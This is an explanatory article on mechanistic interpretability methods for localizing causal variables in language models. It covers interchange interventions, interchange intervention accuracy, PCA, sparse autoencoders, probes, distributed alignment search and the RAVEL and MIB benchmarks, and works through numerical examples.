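# Comparing methods for localizing causal variables in language models

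## What does it mean to find a variable inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. One of its tasks is localization. A researcher picks a quantity that a person can name, such as the continent a city lies in, and looks for the part of the model's internal state that holds this quantity and that the model relies on when it answers. Researchers have several quite different methods for doing this, and since 2024 they have been comparing them on common tests.

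### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Attention heads, which are components inside the layers, move information from one position's stream to another's, so a city name early in a sentence can influence the word at the end. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

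An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. In Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, a residual-stream activation consists of 4,096 numbers. Interpretability papers often call each of these numbers a neuron. In the simplest case, one neuron would represent "continent", another "language", and so on.

Concepts mostly don't correspond to single neurons, because a single neuron usually takes part in representing many concepts. A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds strongly to two unrelated concepts and manipulating it changes the model's behavior on both. Two facts about transformers make this unsurprising. First, the residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that have to communicate through it. By the count of Elhage and colleagues, the layers in the first half of a 50-layer model typically contain about 100 times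 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Second, the stream has no preferred set of axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a single coordinate.

### Variables and high-level causal models

A causal variable is a quantity whose value inside the model affects the model's output. To test a hypothesis about such a variable, researchers write a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that they propose as a description of how the language model does a task. For questions about cities, the algorithm might identify the city in the prompt, look up its continent and its language, store each in a variable, and output the one the prompt asks for.

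*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses two-digit addition as one of its cases. The proposed algorithm is the one children learn at school, and the variable of interest is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The carry is an intermediate step, and a language model could well produce correct sums without having anything like it inside, so correct answers don't show that the model uses this variable. The test is to change the carry in the algorithm, make the supposedly matching change in the language model, and check whether the two still give the same answer.

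For the prompt "17+25=", the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For "30+47=", the carry is 0. If the algorithm computes 17+25 using the carry from 30+47, it outputs 32. Suppose a researcher has a candidate for the carry inside the language model and copies its value from the model's run on the second prompt into its run on the first. If the model also outputs 32, this is good evidence that the candidate represents the carry, partly because 32 is the right answer to neither prompt. If the copy had transferred the whole second problem, the model would have output 77.

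### One interchange intervention in full

The operation in that example has the name interchange intervention (many papers call it activation patching). It involves two prompts. The base input is the one the model is answering, and the counterfactual input, which some papers call the source, is the one that supplies a replacement value. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a test suite built around facts about entities such as cities, illustrate it with Paris and Tokyo. The steps are these:

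1. Run the model on the counterfactual input, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" at some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base input, "Paris is in the continent of", up to the same layer. Without interference it would go on to output "Europe".
3. At the last token of "Paris", overwrite one part of the activation with the same part of the Tokyo activation. Keep everything else as it was.
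4. Let the remaining layers run, and read off the next token.

The last token of the name is a sensible place to look because the model probably gathers information about the entity there. The counterfactual sentence never mentions Asia, so anything about Asia in the recorded activation must come from the model's stored information about Tokyo.

If the output changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the part the researcher swapped carries the continent. If the output stays "Europe", that part does not carry the continent at that layer and token, though the information may be elsewhere in the model.

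The model could also output "Asia" if the swap moved over everything about Tokyo. To check, the researcher repeats the swap, with the same part of the activation and the same Tokyo sentence, on a different base input: "People in Paris speak". If the model outputs "Japanese", the part carries the language as well as the continent. If it outputs "French", the part does not carry the language, but the city's country, time zone and coordinates each still need to be tested with their own prompts.

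The replacement value in this procedure always comes from a real prompt. Some researchers instead set part of an activation to zero or add noise to it, but this can push the model into a state that no input would produce, which makes its behavior hard to interpret.

### Present, used, isolated

The Paris example separates three claims that are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activation. Researchers can test this by training a classifier, known as a probe, to predict a city's continent from the activation. If the probe succeeds on cities it has not seen, the continent can be recovered from the activation, but the model may never use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists probes among the methods that generally give no causal evidence about a concept's role in the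 computation.

The claim that the model uses the information is stronger, and supporting it requires an intervention. The change from "Europe" to "Asia" is evidence from such an intervention.

The strongest of the three claims is that the researcher has isolated the information from the rest. In this example, the evidence is that "French" stays "French". Swapping the entire activation, which researchers call the full-vector baseline, can show that the model uses the information without isolating it. At a suitable layer, the swap should yield both "Asia" and "Japanese", because it brings along everything the model has stored about Tokyo at that token. Isolation is also the claim that researchers have most often left unchecked. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, note that studies seldom measure selectivity, their word for explaining the phenomenon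 of interest and as little else as possible. Authors tend to assume that an explanation is selective if it is small and faithful to the model.

Even isolating a variable in one part of a model does not show that the model represents it only there. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures may also matter to refusal.

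### Featurizers and features

So far "part of the activation" has been vague. If concepts do not line up with neurons, the part to swap can't simply be a handful of the 4,096 numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only when both are 1. Its two neurons compute

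h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

where the coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The obvious high-level causal model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" when both variables are true.

To test whether h₁ holds the first variable, we can use (0, 1) as the base input, where the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, where they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first variable from the counterfactual into the base changes (false, true) to (true, true), so the algorithm predicts "true". Copying h₁ in the same way gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". The hypothesis seems to be wrong.

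We can instead rotate the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees before swapping anything. The new coordinates are y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂. With unrounded coefficients, these equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we copy y₁ from the counterfactual and rotate forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicted. The variable is spread over both neurons, and the first test missed it because it used the wrong axes.

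The rotation here is a featurizer, which is a map from an activation to a new set of coordinates, together with a map back. A feature is one or more of the new coordinates, in this case y₁. To intervene, we translate both activations into the new coordinates, overwrite the feature in the base version with its value from the counterfactual version, and translate the result back so that the model can continue its computation. Swapping raw neurons is the case where the featurizer changes nothing, and the full-vector baseline is the case where the feature includes every coordinate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used this scheme, in which entrants had to upload a featurizer, its inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable.

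A featurizer need not be a rotation. Many researchers suspect that models encode concepts along straight directions in activation space, in which case rotations would be enough. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, think this assumption may be too restrictive and also allow non-linear maps. They treat the choice of coordinates as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

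### Interchange intervention accuracy

One swap proves little, so researchers run many and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the language model gives the output that the high-level causal model predicts. The measure goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). In symbols:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{F\leftarrow c}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

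D is a set of pairs, each with a base input b and a counterfactual input c. The N term is the language model's output on b when feature F is set to the value it has on c. The H term is the causal model's output on b when variable X is set to the value it has on c. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a researcher has a candidate feature for the continent and tries it on four pairs. The language model's outputs here are invented.

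| Base input | Counterfactual input | Causal model predicts | Language model outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | Asia | Asia | 1 |
| Tokyo is in the continent of | Paris is a large city | Europe | Europe | 1 |
| Cairo is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | Asia | Africa | 0 |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo is a large city | French | French | 1 |

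The IIA is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Swapping the full activation instead might well succeed on Cairo and fail on the last row, with "Japanese". That would also give 0.75, even though the two candidates have opposite faults. Without the last row, the full activation would score 3 out of 3 and the more selective feature 2 out of 3. An IIA score therefore means little without a description of the pairs used to compute it. A pair like Paris and Rome can't test for the continent, since the prediction is "Europe" whether or not the swap does anything. Mueller and colleagues warn in *MIB* that careless sampling of counterfactual inputs can leave out the cases that matter. They also drop every pair on which the model gets the base or the counterfactual prompt wrong.

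The score also needs a reference point, because a feature unrelated to the variable can reach 0.5 by chance on a true-or-false task.

Even a perfect IIA can mislead about what the variable is. In their 2023 paper on distributed representations, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model from Google, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A feature at layer 9 matched the proposed variable, whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But they could split this feature almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, so it encoded the two words rather than a judgment about them. They ran the same check on a different network, which they had trained to compare whether pairs of objects are equal. Attempts to extract an object's identity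 from the feature for "these two are equal" stayed at chance level, so that network had computed the relation and stored it separately from the objects.

### Why the field needed head-to-head tests

By the early 2020s, researchers had several families of methods for proposing features: sparse autoencoders, probes, principal component analysis, trained masks over neurons, and learned linear subspaces, of which distributed alignment search (DAS) is the best known. Researchers usually evaluated each with its own metric, such as classification accuracy for probes, reconstruction error for sparse autoencoders, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for DAS, measured on tasks its inventors chose. These figures cannot be compared with one another.

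Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that methods with a featurizer should have a clear advantage over methods that select sets of neurons, but that nobody had benchmarked them. A year later, *MIB* pointed out that it was still unclear whether new methods improved on earlier work, because they had been compared using ad hoc metrics. Both studies addressed this by holding the models, prompts and counterfactual inputs fixed and varying only the method.

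## How do the competing methods work?

Every method in these comparisons has two steps. The researcher first builds coordinates by picking or training a featurizer, then chooses which of those coordinates hold the variable. Mueller and colleagues describe their baselines this way in *MIB*, and the methods differ mainly in what information each step uses.

A step may use no supervision, only a large set of recorded activations. It may use attribute labels, which give the correct value of the attribute for each activation, such as "Asia" for Tokyo. Or it may use counterfactual outputs, which are the answers the language model should give after a swap. Training on labels takes little computation, because the researcher can record the activations once and does not need to run the language model again. Training on counterfactual outputs requires carrying out the swap, running the remaining layers,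 comparing the result with the prediction of the high-level causal model, and backpropagating the error through those layers. Only counterfactual outputs contain information about what the language model does with the activation.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. After subtracting the mean activation, it takes as its first component the unit vector a that maximizes

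$$\sum_{x} \big(\tilde{h}(x)\cdot a\big)^2$$

where h̃(x) is the centered activation on prompt x. The next component maximizes the same sum among directions at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as neurons. Standard linear algebra gives the solution directly, so there is nothing to train. The full set of components forms an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activation (and may also reflect it) without stretching it.

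This objective doesn't include the target variable, such as a continent or a carry digit, so finding the variable depends on how the components are chosen. Researchers have used the name "PCA" for three procedures that choose components with different levels of supervision. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components, with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero by penalizing the sum of their absolute values. They kept the components with weights above a threshold. Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual outputs to train a mask over the components. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) took the first component in *CausalGym*, a test suite built on grammatical contrasts such as singular and plural subjects.

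### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also starts from unlabelled activations, but it produces many more coordinates than the activation has numbers. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of latents f, and a decoder turns the latents back into an approximate activation ĥ:

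$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_h) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors, all learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how active the latents are. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{h \in X} \Big( \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 \Big)$$

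The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Without the sparsity term, a dictionary with more latents than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct the activation perfectly and still not separate any concepts. Limiting how many latents are active at once is meant to make each one represent something a person would recognize.

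Huang and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on Llama2-7B, expanding 4,096 numbers into 16,384 latents. For each type of entity, they used 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity of that type. Mueller and colleagues used the publicly available GemmaScope and LlamaScope autoencoders. Chaudhary and Geiger tested variants of the training method. One, a "top-k" autoencoder from OpenAI, keeps only the k most active latents. Two others, from Apollo Research, were trained with a loss that includes a penalty for changing the language model's output. None of these autoencoders is trained with information about the variable, so, as with PCA, the researcher still has to pick latents with a classifier or a mask.

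### Getting back to the activation

A swap requires converting activations into the new coordinates and back. If the conversion matrix is orthogonal, multiplying by its transpose reverses the conversion exactly, apart from rounding error. PCA, the probes below and distributed alignment search (DAS) all use orthogonal matrices. Binary masking on neurons needs no conversion because it keeps the original coordinates.

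An autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ only approximates the original activation h. If a researcher encodes an activation and decodes it without swapping anything, the model's behavior should stay the same, but it can change because the model now receives ĥ instead of h. Chaudhary and Geiger found that this replacement alone damages GPT-2 small's knowledge of cities. If a swap then fails, the researcher cannot tell whether the latents were wrong or the reconstruction was bad.

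Mueller and colleagues deal with this by keeping the base input's reconstruction error and adding it back after the swap. If f′ is the base input's list of latents with the chosen ones overwritten, the activation that goes back into the model is

$$h' = W_d f' + b_d + (h_b - \hat{h}_b) = h_b + W_d (f' - f_b)$$

Suppose one neuron has the value 2.0 on the base input and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 1.7, an error of 0.3. If the decoder gives 3.1 after the swap, the model receives 3.1 + 0.3 = 3.4. If the latents don't change, the model receives 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, the original value.

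With this, an intervention that changes no latents leaves the activation unchanged, but the swap still can't change anything the autoencoder missed. If some of the information about Paris's continent is in the error term, it stays there when Tokyo's latents are swapped in, and the model receives a mixture of information about the two cities' continents.

### Difference in means and linear probes

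With attribute labels, a researcher can build a coordinate aimed at the variable from the start. The simplest recipe applies to a variable with two values. Average the activations for each value and subtract:

$$a = \mu_1 - \mu_2$$

The difference in means, which some papers call the mass-mean direction, requires no training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that matched pairs of prompts have an advantage, because whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels out in the subtraction.

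The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the neurons, a·h + b, and converts it into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels probable, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularization). The weight vector a is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and a researcher can swap along it as along any other direction.

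These two recipes can give different directions for the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a case where a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature then adds noise to any score measured along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce this noise, which improves classification but turns the probe away from the truth direction. The difference in means is unaffected because the unrelated feature averages out in both classes.

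Another problem with logistic regression is that its direction depends on the size of the penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) refitted a truth probe with four settings, from strong regularization to none, and training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. The paper left the probe out of its main analysis because the features the probe relies on depend on the penalty, and the choice of penalty would have been arbitrary.

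### The relaxed linear adversarial probe

One direction isn't enough for an attribute with many values, such as a city's country. Huang and colleagues therefore used a relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), which looks for a subspace of k dimensions. The method comes from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, who wanted to remove information such as gender from word representations. It amounts to a contest:

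$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{W}\;\sum_{x} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\theta^{\top}\big(I - W^{\top}W\big)\,h(x),\; A_x\Big)$$

The rows of W are k perpendicular unit vectors, and (I − WᵀW)h is the activation with those k directions removed. The classifier θ is trained to predict the attribute value A from what remains. CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the classifier gives the correct answer a high probability. Training alternates between updating the classifier's weights to lower the loss and updating the removed subspace to raise it. Ideally, once the final subspace is removed, no linear classifier can predict A from the remaining activation.

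Ravfogel and colleagues "relax" the problem by allowing averages of projection matrices during training. Such an average is generally not a projection matrix, which makes the set of projections alone hard to search with gradient methods. After each training step, they move the matrix back into the larger set that includes these averages.

The weights of an ordinary classifier may give the wrong direction to remove, because the direction that predicts a label best is often not the one whose removal destroys the prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for linear regression. If the rows of a matrix X are centered activations and y is a vector of labels, the best predictor points along (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction to remove is Xᵀy. For a label with two values, Xᵀy is parallel to the difference in means.

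Huang and colleagues use the first k coordinates of a rotation as the removed subspace and the remaining coordinates as the rest of the space, so a single round of training covers both steps. They tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 and kept the size that gave the best swaps on held-out development data. Even this method therefore uses some counterfactual information to choose k, but it uses none in training.

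### Binary masking

Differential binary masking (DBM) leaves the coordinates as they are and trains only the choice. Each coordinate i gets one adjustable number, mᵢ, and the model receives a blend of the two activations:

$$h' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\odot h_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot h_c$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. When σ(mᵢ/T) is 0, coordinate i keeps its base value, and when it is 1, coordinate i takes its counterfactual value.

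An on/off switch has no gradient for the optimizer to follow, so the mask uses a gradual blend whose sharpness depends on a temperature T. With mᵢ = 0.5, the blend takes 62% of the counterfactual value at T = 1, 99% at T = 0.1, and practically all of it at T = 0.01. With mᵢ = −0.5, it takes 38%, 0.7%, and practically none. Researchers lower T during training so that the mask starts out gradual and ends up nearly on/off. Mueller and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.01, and Huang and colleagues from 0.01 to 0.0000001.

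The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the output that the high-level causal model predicts. Huang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the mask small, while Mueller and colleagues use none. The same procedure works on neurons, principal components or autoencoder latents, so *MIB* compares unsupervised coordinates fairly by training the same kind of mask for each set on the same pairs of prompts.

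### Distributed alignment search

A mask can only pick from the coordinates it gets. DAS uses counterfactual outputs to build the coordinates as well. The original paper by Geiger and colleagues starts from a random rotation matrix R and repeats these steps:

1. Carry out an interchange intervention on the first k of the coordinates that R produces.
2. Compute the cross-entropy between the model's output and the high-level causal model's prediction.
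3. Adjust R to lower this loss, keeping it orthogonal. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

In the notation used for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the objective is

$$\min_{R}\;\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathrm{CE}\big(N_{F\leftarrow c}(b),\;H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)\big)$$

This is close to training directly on IIA, but with a smooth loss instead of a count of matches. R can be any rotation, so it can bring any k-dimensional subspace into the first k positions, and training chooses which one without a separate selection step. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus an extra one for activity irrelevant to the behavior.

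For a 4,096-number activation, R has 16.8 million entries, and keeping 4,096 vectors perpendicular is expensive. Huang and colleagues train only the k vectors that span the feature, as the rows of a smaller matrix W, and write the swap as

$$h' = (I - W^{\top}W)\,h_b + W^{\top}W\,h_c$$

The base input supplies everything outside the subspace and the counterfactual input supplies everything inside it. When k is 1 and a is the single unit vector, this becomes the formula that Arora and colleagues use for every direction they test:

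$$h' = h_b + \big((h_c - h_b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

The researcher still has to pick k. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry digit, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for facts about cities, and half for the answer token in multiple-choice questions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that trying every k for a 1,024-number activation would take 1,024 training runs. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns k along with the rotation, using a boundary that starts out blurred and sharpens as a temperature parameter falls. Training can also get stuck in a poor solution, so they ran every experiment from three random starting points and reported the best result.

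### Multi-task DAS

The DAS loss in *RAVEL* asks only that the target attribute change. A subspace that carries the continent, the language and the time zone together can satisfy it perfectly. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a term for each of the other attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*)$$

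A is the target attribute and 𝒜 is the full set of attributes. The first term is the ordinary DAS loss. The isolation terms apply the same swap to prompts about the other attributes and are low when the answers don't change. A city in *RAVEL* has five other attributes, so each isolation term has a weight of one fifth, and together they count as much as the target term. Huang and colleagues add the same isolation terms to the loss for binary masking.

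Papers use different names for the same method. Chaudhary and Geiger train what they call DAS on prompts about both country and continent, where one answer has to change and the other has to stay the same. Huang and colleagues call this method MDAS.

### A two-dimensional example

A toy case shows how the supervision affects the direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The model answers "yes" when h₁ is above zero and "no" otherwise, and h₂ has no effect on the answer. There are six prompts.

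| Prompt | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | yes |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | no |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | no |
| 6 | −1 | 4 | no |

The variance of h₂ is 16, compared with 1 for h₁, and the sign of h₂ matches the answer in four of the six prompts. We want to localize the answer, so a successful swap should make the model give the counterfactual prompt's answer. Pairing each prompt with every prompt, including itself, gives 36 swaps.

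The first principal component is about (0.09, 0.996), almost exactly the h₂ axis, because most of the variance is along h₂. Swapping its value from prompt 4 into prompt 1 changes h₁ from 1 to 0.28, and the model still outputs "yes". None of the 36 swaps changes the output, so the IIA of 18/36 comes entirely from pairs whose prompts already had the same answer.

The difference in means is (2, 2.67), which as a unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). Swapping from prompt 4 into prompt 1 now takes h₁ to −3.56, and the model correctly outputs "no". But swapping from prompt 3 into prompt 1 takes h₁ to −2.84, and the model outputs "no" although both prompts have the answer "yes". The two prompts differ only in h₂, but swapping along the slanted direction turns that difference into a change in h₁. Overall, 22 of the 36 swaps give the correct answer. Matched pairs would have prevented this, because if every "yes"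 prompt had a "no" partner with the same h₂, the difference in means would have been (2, 0).

The direction logistic regression finds depends on the penalty. With almost no penalty it approaches (1, 0), and with a very heavy one it approaches the difference in means. An intermediate penalty, which adds 0.57 times half the squared length of the weight vector to the average loss, gives the direction (5, 1), or (0.98, 0.20) as a unit vector. This probe classifies all six prompts correctly, but swapping along its direction succeeds on only 30 of the 36 pairs. It fails, for example, on the swap from prompt 3 into prompt 1, where h₁ drops to −0.54.

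DAS learns a direction very close to (1, 0), and all 36 swaps succeed. The direction is slightly off because the loss uses probabilities rather than answers. If the model gives "yes" a probability of σ(5h₁), the best direction lies about half a degree off the h₁ axis, since a slight tilt makes the model a little more confident on average. Any direction within 7 degrees of the axis gives the right answer for every pair. A binary mask over the two neurons would also find h₁, but only because the example puts the variable on a single neuron.

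DAS could also have gone wrong in this example. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) observe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap works only if the prompts differ along the direction and movement along it can affect the output. A slanted direction can meet the first condition through one component and the second through another. In the successful swap along the difference in means, h₁ moved by 4.56, and 3.84 of that came from h₂, which the model ignores. DAS avoided such directions here because some of its training pairs included prompts where h₂ disagrees with the answer. With only prompts 1, 2, 4 and 5, where h₂ always agrees with the answer, any direction up to 83 degrees from the h₁ axis towards the h₂ axis would get every pair right, including the first principal component, so DAS would have had no good reason to choose (1, 0).

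### The methods side by side

The counts below assume an activation of 4,096 numbers, an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and, for DAS and MDAS, k = 512. They include every matrix entry, although requiring the directions to be perpendicular leaves somewhat fewer free to vary. When a study chooses coordinates with a classifier instead of a mask, the classifier has one weight per coordinate for each attribute value.

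| Method | Supervision for building coordinates | Supervision for choosing coordinates | Invertible? | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector baseline | None | None (takes all) | Exactly | 0 |
| PCA | None | Attribute labels or counterfactual outputs | Exactly | 0, plus 4,096 for a mask |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | Attribute labels or counterfactual outputs | Only with the error term added back | About 134 million, plus 16,384 for a mask |
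| Difference in means | Attribute labels | None (one direction) | Exactly | 0 |
| Logistic regression probe, two values | Attribute labels | None (one direction) | Exactly | 4,097 |
| RLAP | Attribute labels | Attribute labels, in the same training | Exactly | 16.8 million, plus a classifier |
| Binary masking on neurons | None | Counterfactual outputs | Exactly | 4,096 |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs | Counterfactual outputs, in the same training | Exactly | 2.1 million |
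| MDAS | Counterfactual outputs, including answers that must not change | The same, in the same training | Exactly | 2.1 million |

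## How do the shared test suites score a method?

Much of the evidence on how these methods compare comes from three test suites: RAVEL, the causal variable track of MIB, and SAEBench, which covers only sparse autoencoders. All three contain a task called RAVEL, but they run it so differently that its scores can't be compared across suites.

### RAVEL

RAVEL stands for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models". Huang and colleagues built it from five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

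| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

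The attributes overlap to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent. Its time zone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less related but have the same possible answers. Huang and colleagues do not assume that a language model represents all of these attributes separately, so if two prove inseparable, they count that as evidence about how the model organizes its knowledge.

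The dataset has two kinds of prompt. Attribute prompts ask for an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some use JSON format, because the model's training data may have included such facts in that form, and some show a few solved examples before the question. Entity prompts, which Huang and colleagues took from Wikipedia, mention the entity without asking for any of its attributes. The base input is always an attribute prompt, but the counterfactual input can be either kind.

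Each test case also names a target attribute, and the answer should change only if the base input asks about that attribute. The Cause score is how often the answer changes when it should, the Iso score is how often it stays the same when it should, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. A swap that has no effect scores about 0.5, since it fails nearly all the Cause cases and passes the Iso ones. The result for an entity type is the average Disentangle score over its attributes.

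Before testing a language model, Huang and colleagues discard most of the facts it gets wrong, because they want to explain why models succeed and because different methods might have different biases on wrong answers. As a result, scores for two language models are based on somewhat different sets of facts.

RAVEL tests generalization in two settings. The Entity setting keeps the prompt templates the same and splits the entities, with half for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. For the 3,552 cities, that is 1,776, 888 and 888 before any filtering. A feature that works only for the cities it was trained on will fail this test. The Context setting keeps the entities the same and splits the templates in the same proportions, so the feature has to work for new wordings.

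In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues intervened at the last token of the entity's name in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers and reported each method's highest score on the test data. Because they chose the layer using this data, the reported scores are probably a little higher than the same features would get on new prompts.

### The causal variable track of MIB

Mueller and colleagues wanted a wider range of tasks than RAVEL, which covers one kind of knowledge, and CausalGym, which covers only grammar. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has one track for finding circuits, which are networks of components that carry out a task, and another for finding causal variables. The causal variable track has five tasks.

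| Task | Example | Variables to find | Models | Training / public test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | Position of the correct option; letter of the answer | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 110 / 50 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), easy part | A school science question with four options | The same two | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 2,251 / 1,188 |
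| Two-digit addition | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | The carry | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 34,400 / 1,000 |
| RAVEL, cities only | "Paris is on the continent of" | Country, continent, language | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 100,000 / 1,000 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Position and name of the subject | GPT-2 small | 10,000 / 1,000 |

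Interpretability researchers had already studied addition and IOI at length. Mueller and colleagues added the multiple-choice tasks, which few had studied, so that progress on the benchmark would not just reflect methods tuned to familiar examples.

Each task comes with a high-level causal model. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the correct option, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position. It does not cover how the language model knows which option is correct. For addition, the algorithm is the school method with a carry, and for RAVEL it looks up a city's attributes. In RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute and half about another, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) amounts to an average of Cause and Iso.

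MIB's causal variable track includes Gemma-2 on addition, where the model's accuracy is 65%, and Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on RAVEL, where their accuracies are 70.5% and 66.5%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, however, describes MIB as focusing on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Mueller and colleagues drop the input pairs that the model gets wrong, so a method's score covers only the part of the task the model can do.

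### Counterfactuals that separate two hypotheses

In a multiple-choice question, the correct option's position and letter normally correspond, so if the correct option is fourth, the answer is D. To tell the two variables apart, Mueller and colleagues change the counterfactual input in three ways.

For example, the base input might ask what color salmon meat is, with the options A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The answer is D.

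| Change in the counterfactual input | Its options | Its answer | Prediction if the feature holds the position | Prediction if the feature holds the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C | C |
| Letters | E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L | D | L |
| Both | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F | C | F |

When only the position changes, the two hypotheses predict the same output, so these pairs can't distinguish them. When both change, the counterfactual input's correct option is third and has the letter F. If the feature holds the position, the language model should look up the third option of the base input and output C. If the feature holds the letter, it should output F, although F is not among the base input's options. Neither output is D, so a swap that doesn't change the output fails under both hypotheses.

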